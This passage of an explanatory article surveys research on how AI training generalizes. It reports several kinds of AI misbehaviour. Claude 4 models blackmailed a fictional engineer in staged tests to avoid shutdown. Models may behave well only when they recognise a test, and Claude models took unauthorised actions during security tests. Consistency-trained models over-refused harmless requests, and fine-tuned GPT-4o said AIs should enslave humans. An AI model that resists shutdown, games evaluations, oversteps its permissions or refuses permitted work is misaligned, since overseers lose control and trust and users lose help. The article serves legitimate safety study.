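They also tried to enforce consistency directly. For each image, they ran the model on both the original instruction and a paraphrase, and penalized any difference between the two sets of predicted movements. When they trained on an even mix of original and reworded instructions, a paraphrase lowered the score by 2.8 points with the penalty and 4.0 points without it, but the intervals overlapped almost entirely. The penalty also made no measurable difference compared with training on paraphrases alone. The demonstrations already pair every wording with the same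 correct movement, so ordinary training makes the predictions similar without the penalty.

Varying the instructions only at test time was a poor substitute for varying them in training. When Li and colleagues ran the unmodified model on three paraphrases at every step and used the most central of the three movements, it succeeded 53.2% of the time. This was slightly better than with one paraphrase but far worse than with the original instruction, because choosing among the movements can't remove errors that all three paraphrases cause.

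### How many instructions a model needs

The robot had to follow familiar instructions in new words. Following instructions for new tasks is harder. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) studied this in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, using a task simple enough that the instructions can be counted exactly. Each example contains a rule and a string, and the model has to apply the rule to the first match in the string. For instance, the rule "replace *an* with *o*" turns *banana* into *boana*.

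In one experiment, researchers trained small models from scratch on a million examples each, varying only the number of different rules the examples covered. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples per rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change was abrupt, at around 400 to 500 rules. One plausible reason is that a model can memorize what to do for each rule when there are few, but with enough rules it becomes easier to learn to read the rule itself.

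The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. Some models saw only rules with heavily restricted letter patterns: runs of repeated letters, repeated sequences or mirrored sequences. A model trained on one of these types scored zero on less restricted rules. Combining repeated letters with repeated sequences didn't help, but combining all three types did if there were enough rules.

In another experiment, the researchers varied how often the letters to be replaced appeared in a training string, then tested the models on strings with anywhere from 1 to 20 occurrences:

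| Occurrences in training strings | 2,000 rules | 1,000 rules | 500 rules | 200 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 88% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 84% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 73% | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 94% | 94% | 62% | 0% |

The model did better when trained on 1,000 rules with mixed counts than on 2,000 rules with any single count. With only 200 rules, mixing the counts did not help. The test changed both the rules and the counts, and variety in one during training could not make up for too little variety in the other.

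In a follow-up, *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to apply rules of algebra. Training on more rules again improved accuracy on new ones, with the total number of examples fixed at 50,000. They also trained the model to specialize in a few rules and tested it on more complex expressions than it had seen. Accuracy rose as they replaced some of the specialist examples with examples of other rules, then fell as they replaced more.

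Later work supports the importance of variety but not the threshold of several hundred. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) examined requests such as answering within a set number of sentences. Many models scored above 80% on a popular test built from 25 types of request, but leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on 58 new types. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-weight model on the 25 old types and 29 others that were not in the new test, and its score on the new test rose from 28.9% to about 45%. A few dozen types were therefore enough for a clear gain, probably because the model already understood ordinary language, unlike the small string-rewriting models.

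This training also made the model worse at general chat, because it rewarded only obedience to the added request. If asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, such a model tends to put the restriction ahead of the recipe. Its score on a test of general chat quality fell from 33.5% before the training to 21.3% after it.

Training also does not have to cover every case. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models on an arithmetic puzzle, with a random half of the possible solution patterns. The trained models' solutions included more than 95% of all the patterns. However, the smaller model generalized less well to larger puzzles than it did after training on the full set of patterns.

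### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

If a developer already knows which cue causes trouble, there is a more direct approach. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, and the accidental cue is the user's stated opinion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 to ignore it in three steps:

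1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with no opinion attached, and save its answer.
2. Add a sentence in which the user suggests that a randomly chosen option is correct.
3. Fine-tune the model to give its saved answer to the altered question.

Because the choice in the second step is random, the user's suggestion is sometimes right. The model therefore can't do well by rejecting every suggestion, and has to treat suggestions as uninformative.

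Before training, GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested it. Consistency training cut this to 3 points on new kinds of question, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own answers to unaltered questions. It also reduced the average effect of eight other biases that were not in the training data from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. Training greatly reduced the influence of a wrongly answered example in the prompt, but hardly changed the model's tendency to switch its preference between two texts when their order changed. Chua and colleagues suggest that the effect of order is harder to correct because there is no sentence in the prompt for the model to ignore.

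This method also used varied training data, in which the user's suggestion appeared in 64 paraphrases and a negated version, at different points in the prompt. After training, 63% of the average effect of the other biases remained, compared with 80% when the training data used a single version of the suggestion.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models. They also tested a version that matches the model's internal activity on the two prompts instead of its answers. They compared both versions with fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5, and with preference training, which raises the probability of the answer given without the cue relative to the answer given with it.

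| Training | Gemma 3 27B avoids sycophancy | Gemini 2.5 Flash avoids sycophancy | Gemini 2.5 Flash accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Consistent answers | 79.5% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Consistent internal activity | 80.1% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Answers from an older model | 73.0% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Preference training | 72.5% | 73.0% | 89.6% |

Training examples can separate a cue from the correct answer only if their answers are good. The training in the fourth row also included questions with misleading suggestions, but the answers came from a weaker model, and Gemini became more sycophantic and much less accurate.

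Consistency training and varied training both present the same request with and without a cue and train the model towards one response. The main difference is that varied training takes this response from a demonstration or written answer, while consistency training takes it from the model's own behaviour without the cue. The robot study had demonstrations of the correct movement for every wording, so a consistency penalty could add little. Consistency training is most useful when nobody has written correct answers but the model already behaves well without the cue. If the model behaves badly without the cue, consistency training can spread that behaviour to more prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

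It can also teach a model to ignore or refuse too much. Irpan and colleagues used the same method against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. On one test, the success rate of these attacks on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests resembling attacks that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Every training example had a refusal as its target, so refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak fitted the data perfectly. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples with helpful answers would fix this.

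### Choosing what to vary

Variety makes a behaviour more robust when it separates the intended trigger from a cue that would otherwise predict the correct response just as well. A developer can change the cue while keeping the correct response the same, as with paraphrased instructions, or keep the cue while changing the correct response, as with harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. A model trained only in the first way may learn to respond the same way to everything.

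Li and colleagues tested a stronger robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, on a set of tasks that involved fetching objects. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered its score by only 1.6 points, but when the instruction named the wrong object, the model still fetched the usual one for that scene 96.4% of the time. It had learned to recognise the task from the scene, so training on more paraphrases would not have helped. It needed examples that paired the same scene with instructions for different tasks. In another set, where all ten tasks shared one scene, the model never completed the original task when given the wrong instruction.

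The range of variation matters too. Langosco and colleagues varied the goal's position within a region near the corner of a maze, and the agent continued to rely on location until that region was quite large. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on one range of limits, such as 20 to 40 sentences, and tested them on another, such as 1 to 20. These models did worse than models trained on the test range, but models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well or better.

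Some features of the training context can stay fixed without much harm. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained a model on single prompts that each contained many requirements, and on two outside tests the model improved most in conversations with several turns. The paper's explanation is that keeping track of many requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive together or one by one. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to vary something other than the number of turns. For example, if good behaviour might depend on a plain chat, the developer could add unneeded tool definitions to safety training.

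Varying the levels in CoinRun taught the agents to get past unfamiliar obstacles, but it also made them better at reaching the end of a level whether or not the coin was there. A developer who measured only how well they handled new levels would have seen steady progress, because the coin was still at the end of each one.

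## Training safety behaviours and values across many situations

Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models. Most of the training meant to make them harmless consisted of chats without software tools. The chats covered many topics, but their format, like the coin's position, hardly varied. In staged tests that gave them tools, a goal and a reason to misbehave, the models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

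Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. First, safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Second, training in other skills might have encouraged it. Third, safety training might have left a gap, which the models filled with what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. They favour the third explanation, partly because further reinforcement learning for harmlessness improved behaviour in these tests. That improvement is evidence against the first explanation, but it provides little evidence about the second, because those runs left out training in other skills.

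Another experiment suggests that the good behaviour depended partly on the AI being called Claude. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. The name Claude had accompanied good behaviour in training, so it may have become an accidental cue.

### Refusals with and without reasons

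Kutasov and colleagues found that fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on scenarios like those in three honeypot tests had surprisingly little effect on its average rate of misbehaviour in the tests, which involved blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude write scenarios in which an assistant could achieve its goal by unethical means, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do so.

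They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, with extra instructions in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's message). The most effective version told the assistant to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly and oppose deception. They removed these extra instructions before training the model on the responses.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypot tests |
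|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The assistant declined to misbehave in both the second and third rows, but it explained its reasons more fully in the third. In the transcript about altering performance data, for example, it also concluded that the performance measure was unfair and planned to object through proper channels. Both datasets used the same kind of scenario, so a greater variety of situations probably does not explain the drop from 15% to 3%.

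In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only advises. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude explains the risks, suggests ways to speed up approval and lets the people responsible for the grid decide where to set the limit.

Training on this dataset matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about 1/28 as many tokens. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on either the small or the large set of test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

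The variety of the advice may not explain the improvement, because several other things changed too. The dilemma was now the user's rather than the assistant's, the scenarios came from a list of principles in Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should act and why), and Claude rewrote each response to fit that constitution more closely.

Kutasov and colleagues tested two of the steps separately. In one, Claude rewrote the users' messages to make them more natural and remove recurring patterns. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 2% instead of 1%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the step that rewrote the responses, the rate was 19%, barely below the original model's 22%, so a varied set of dilemmas did little good without carefully written responses.

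This doesn't show that variety was unnecessary, because the messages already covered many principles and types of request before anyone rewrote them, and a rate of 1% leaves little room for improvement. Measuring how much variety contributed would require a comparison with a narrow set of dilemmas that had equally polished responses. The test also can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of stated reasons, because rewriting a response could improve its advice, explanation and tone at once.

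### Tools that nobody needs

One experiment varied the context while keeping the requests the same. Kutasov and colleagues trained an early version of Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning on chats in which users made harmful requests or tried to get around the model's safeguards. Most of these chats had no system prompt, or a short, simple one.

They then made versions with unneeded tools and longer, more varied system prompts, some describing a situation where helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. A person was always present, so the chats still differed a lot from tests in which the model works alone.

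Adding these versions to the ordinary chats made the model improve faster on the honeypot tests. Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant in their results, although they call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in their introduction.

This is good evidence that the context of a request matters, but not that training needs many different contexts. The tools and system prompts changed together, so either could be responsible. The honeypot tests also have tools and detailed system prompts, so the new chats resembled the tests more closely than the old ones did. And a system prompt that offers an excuse for a harmful request makes refusing harder, so the model may have benefited from more difficult practice.

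The coin experiments suggest a simpler explanation than variety. If models had learned to behave well only when no tools were present, adding the same tools to some of the chats would be enough to undo this. Comparing one fixed set of tools and instructions with many different sets would show whether variety itself helped.

### A constitution in many kinds of document

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach models about Claude's constitution. To write the documents, Claude first listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It divided these into several thousand subtypes, for example a French podcast sceptical about AI progress. It then wrote several documents for each subtype and revised them. The collection also included stories that show AIs behaving admirably and narrate their thoughts and motives.

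Training on a large collection of documents with an emphasis on stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by factors of 1.3 to 3.

The results improved as the collections grew, up to about 350 million tokens. But the larger collections had both more text and more kinds of text, and the smaller ones were not random samples of the larger ones. Documents that resembled ordinary web text worked better than other types, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute this partly to the varied formats of those documents. They did not test this separately by varying the number of formats while keeping the amount of text fixed. They are also unsure whether the stories needed to emphasize healthy psychology, since any stories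 about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

A comparison of training on documents with training on chats used more similar content for both. Claude wrote questions that each set of documents could answer and rewrote the documents as replies. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats, and invented fewer details about it. Their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values, which require applying what they learned.

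Even after this training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn a detailed description of a character without fully applying it to its own behaviour.

The benefits survived reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues compared a version of a smaller model that had not trained on the documents with three versions that had trained on them and then on different sets of chats. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the three trained on the documents kept their advantage. This is encouraging, though the reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the documents.

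OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, one model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that made good choices. A second trained on documents about AIs that made bad choices, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

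On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good examples ranked first and the one trained on bad examples ranked last, as expected. In more realistic chats, these two models usually scored similarly. In tests where the model had to act, average scores did not differ significantly between the three models.

The documents included research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries, so a lack of varied formats can't explain the result. But they all described AIs choosing between good and bad actions in similar scenarios. OpenAI used different content from Kutasov and colleagues, and left out the chat training on good behaviour that might have reinforced that content. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that varied documents need suitable later training.

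### Explaining the examples in advance

Another way to improve generalization is to explain the intended behaviour before showing examples of it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained model on varied documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave. They then fine-tuned it on chats that demonstrated the behaviour.

Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. A model that prefers cream cheese to Brie might value affordable things or things associated with America. They wrote a specification for each explanation and trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one on documents about each specification. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences.

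The model given the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The model given the American documents favoured pro-American political and cultural positions. The documents had less effect without the cheese chats. The documents therefore determined how the models generalized from identical examples, even though the fine-tuning data contained no new contexts.

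For a more realistic test, the researchers wrote a specification about how an AI should respond to threats to its goals or continued existence. It explained, for instance, why fear of being replaced can distort judgment. They fine-tuned the model only on short conversations, but tested it as a company's email agent that discovered the company might replace it and had opportunities to do harm.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misbehaviour | Qwen3-32B misbehaviour |
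|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues also varied the number of training conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, models needed only a tenth to a sixtieth as many conversations to get similar results, though that comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. Given enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, so for that model their main effect may have been to reduce the number of conversations it needed.

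A third experiment compared explaining rules with adding more of them. It used three specifications that shared the same five rules. One gave only those rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added many detailed rules. The two expanded specifications were the same length, and training used the same number of tokens for all three.

Adding reasons and adding detailed rules both reduced misbehaviour and the share of cases in which a model twisted its safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, this share fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with more rules. For Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with more rules. Reasons therefore look more useful against this failure, but broader coverage also helped. This comparison is fairer than most because the amount of text stayed the same.

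### When every example fits two motives

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training can undo such explanations. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter under which crews are assigned by skill and a fair division of work, with no mention of price.

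GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, first trained on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general training in following instructions, it learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and picking the lowest price led to the same choice. The examples used 90 templates, including memos, tables, letters and telegrams.

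When the charter and the lowest price later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that chose the cheapest crew against the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite case, a model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

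The 90 templates varied how the task looked, but none of the original examples separated the two motives. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels helped agents learn the intended goal, but here a model learned the wrong goal when 2% of its examples separated the motives. Even rare examples of this kind can have a large effect, so they have to show the right answer.

The change was hard to detect in conversation because the model that now usually chose the cheapest crew still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. It had also become more sensitive to price, following the charter less as doing so became more expensive.

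Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach models rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Models learned five demonstrated parts of the charter with or without the documents. For two parts that the examples did not demonstrate, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53%, but a smaller Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two parts at equal length instead of giving worked examples.

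The effect of the charter documents also depended on the method of later training. In another Gemma model, they raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When models learned an invented programming language, their use of rules that appeared only in documents declined during fine-tuning.

Baines and colleagues mostly used one training run per condition and a fairly simple task. They followed public methods, and companies may have better ones. Still, their results qualify those of Li and colleagues. Explanations can settle what ambiguous examples mean, but a few contrary examples can override the explanations.

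In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied ambiguous examples without any documents to explain them. The models learned from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Each prompt showed a user's choices between two AI products. For example, the user might always choose a product that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language.

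The final question swapped the styles, so the model had to predict whether this user would choose an informal product that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. Across nine models, predictions followed the value 30% of the time and the style 70% of the time.

Adding more examples barely changed the rate, which was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. The examples described different tasks, but none separated the value from the style, so adding more could not rule out the style.

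A low score may include some reasonable answers, because the user might really have cared about style. But telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%, and having them reason before answering lowered it to 25%. When the researchers told the models which values the options represented, the models identified the right options accurately. The models therefore seem to have trouble inferring the value from the choices.

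The benchmark is weaker evidence about training than about how models interpret a prompt. It also used models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models had replaced by late 2026.

### The case for broader alignment data

Developers can't write an example for every situation a model will meet, but they can add more kinds of decision and place each in more settings. For example, if a model has learned to keep honest records only when a user is watching, training could include records that nobody seems likely to check. Training on varied settings should then favour honesty in general over honesty only under supervision.

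Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) offer some of the best evidence for this approach in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The conversations covered health, education, science, law, engineering and other subjects, and often included pressure or competing incentives.

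They mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training without it. The model trained with the data did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and of cheating to earn a reward. When they left out the health and science conversations, the model still improved on health tests.

But training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour in other subjects, just as harmful traits can spread from narrow data. The health conversations may still have varied in ways other than subject, such as the trait they tested or the pressure on the model. Comparing training on one subject with training on several, using the same number of conversations, would show how much the extra subjects add.

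The trained model also resisted prompts designed to make it behave harmfully, but responded as much as before to prompts that encouraged helpful answers. Later fine-tuning on bad medical advice did much less damage to its behaviour outside medicine than to that of a comparison model. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning could account for some of this resistance.

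Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) independently supports training on advice. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on single exchanges in which users faced difficult situations, and its behaviour improved to varying degrees in four very different tests. In one, Gemini played a therapist whose client described increasingly severe delusions. In another, an auditing model pressured Gemini to abandon a trait, adjusting its approach over five turns.

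Documents about the desired traits were harder to use. Gemini learned to name the traits before its behaviour reliably changed, and early attempts badly damaged its other abilities. The researchers eventually got gains on most tests, and they suspect that critiquing and rewriting the examples was the most important step. Their suspicion is consistent with the results from Claude.

They also found that a dataset can teach a bad habit even if every example is reasonable. To teach Gemini to check with users when necessary, they wrote examples in which it asked about unclear requests. Gemini then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

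The scenarios varied, but all of them called for a clarifying question, so a model could fit the data by always asking one. Varied training data therefore also needs to include ordinary situations in which the trait should not appear. Mixing in the usual chat data helped, and harmless requests with helpful answers should similarly help a model that has learned to refuse too much.

### Behaving well only in tests

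A more serious objection is that artificial scenarios may be recognisably similar. For example, an AI might discover a secret, face an urgent deadline and have the very tool it needs to misbehave. If good behaviour is rewarded in every such scenario, a model could learn to behave well in general, or only when a situation looks like a test. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not separate these two rules, because both earn the reward.

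Developers already know that generated text is repetitive. Kutasov and colleagues complained that too many system prompts began with "You are", and that users introduced themselves by name or wrote long, well-organised messages. They told Claude to avoid certain names, including Sarah and Chen, which kept appearing in its documents.

Google DeepMind automated the search for such patterns. A language model looks for recurring features in batches of examples, combines similar findings and counts how often each occurs in a larger sample. In one dataset, many responses began by answering the user's question or claim directly, and many began by validating the user's emotions.

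The researchers removed the examples with each pattern in turn and trained new models. Direct openings fell from 52% to 41% of responses, and emotional openings fell from 26% to 20%. Scores on the test about delusions hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed both patterns. This method can remove patterns that a language model detects, but the remaining examples may share features that the model fails to detect.

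A model that recognises when it is being tested can look much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 20% if it recognises none of the test scenarios, but only 1% if it recognises 95% of them, even though it behaves the same way in real situations.

A model may also believe it is being tested without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. They used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases of this.

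Test results could therefore be misleading, but this does not prove that recognizing tests caused the improvements described here. The advice dataset contained no scenes in which the AI itself could misbehave, so models are unlikely to have simply learned to spot honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues also used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the original blackmail scenario. But neither fact rules out that models respond differently to any text that seems artificial, and the broader audits are staged too. OpenAI raises the same concern about midtraining, which might make models better at noticing tests instead of better behaved.

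### Where matters stood in late 2026

Training against known failures can carry over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, researchers could already measure these problems, and developers can't aim training at a failure that nobody has noticed.

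Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Both problems had persisted despite better results on staged tests.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on understanding the internal workings of Anthropic's models for the company, wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the successful experiments, since a method can transfer to several new tests and still fail in many other situations.

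Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who rely on written reasoning may therefore find it harder to tell whether a model behaves well because it has learned a value or because it has recognised a test.

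## Narrow training that spreads, and fixed contexts that confine

Good behaviour often spreads less than developers hope, even when they train it in varied situations, but bad behaviour can spread far beyond its training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, began to give hostile and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. They called this "emergent misalignment".

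### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the training data consisted of 6,000 examples in which a user asked for simple code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The data did not label the code as insecure or mention philosophy, marriage or the future of humanity. Yet when researchers asked the trained model for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. It also suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had "had enough" of their husband.

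The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is fairer because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Owain Evans, a co-author of the study, describes three comparison models in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. The first learned to answer the same requests with secure code and showed no misalignment. The second learned to write the same insecure code, but for users who asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. It showed almost no misalignment. The third learned to comply with harmful requests and behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests.

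The teaching control is the most informative because both models learned to write the same code, and only the request differed. An assistant that gives a beginner flawed code without a warning harms someone who trusts it, whereas one that gives a teacher flawed code on request is helping.

### Fewer examples, more passes

Betley and colleagues also trained models on smaller subsets of the insecure code, with more passes so that training lasted about as long as on the full set. The models that saw more unique examples became more misaligned.

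The length of training can't explain the difference, which supports the idea that variety matters. A model that sees a small set of examples repeatedly can memorize each flaw. Memorizing is harder across thousands of different tasks and flaws, and the main thing those examples still share is an assistant that quietly harms its user. Variety probably helps in the experiments with facts for a similar reason. Here, though, the trait that generalized was unwanted, so making a flawed dataset more varied can make the flaw spread further.

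The comparison also shows that varied training examples don't have to include the contexts in which a behaviour later appears. All the examples were coding tasks in much the same format, but the misaligned answers were about topics other than coding, such as boredom and husbands.

The number of unique examples is a fairly crude measure, because two subsets of the same size can produce quite different models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examined which harmful training examples cause the misalignment. Removing 20% of them could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

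### How general the effect is

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Training GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars recommended robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

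The training data does not have to be harmful. Betley and colleagues got the same effect from sequences of numbers that included 666 and 911. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, got it from unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

Fine-tuning itself may cause some of the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. The most down-voted answers caused broad misalignment, but the most up-voted ones also caused some. Schreiber and Goldstein allow for this by comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code.

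With that stricter measure, the effect was much less common. Only 2 of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. It also appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 but was not yet measurably misaligned. Evans reports a gap between the insecure and secure models very early. The two findings may be compatible, because Evans's graphs show the probability of misaligned answers, which can rise well before a model starts to give them often.

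### Why the trait is general

In Evans's account, each training update makes the assistant a little more malicious, because a malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code without saying so. The assistant could do well in training by being malicious only when writing code, but no example penalizes malice anywhere else. The training data therefore fits "be malicious when writing code" and "be malicious everywhere" equally well, as with the coin in CoinRun.

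That explains why models can learn the general trait, but not why they so often learn it instead of the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. They also tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by changing the learning rate schedule, but found no schedule that clearly helped. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggests that LoRA adapters have too few adjustable weights to teach a new skill separately, so training changes the model's general character instead. Misalignment peaked in adapters of intermediate size, which fits this explanation only if the smallest adapters were too limited to learn much.

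Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, to find which features became more active after training on bad advice. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it in the misaligned models made them less so.

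On this account, pretraining has already taught the model what such characters are like. The training rewards bad advice, and strengthening the character makes bad advice more likely, along with the rest of the character's behaviour. The same could be true of good traits, and might help explain why training Claude to advise users on ethics improved its conduct when it acted alone. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found such features in four open models. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features, and found stories about villains and domination.

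Fine-tuning might instead erode earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes in its subtitle. Schreiber and Goldstein have some evidence for this, because the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also found features that became less active, and restoring some of them realigned the models. But erosion can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Evans reports the same effect in models that had only been pretrained before fine-tuning.

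### Asking for a trait to avoid teaching it

The teaching control suggests that a developer could stop the trait from spreading by adding a request for insecure code to the training data. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. The developer puts an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before every training example, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

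Their simplest experiment separates two harmless traits:

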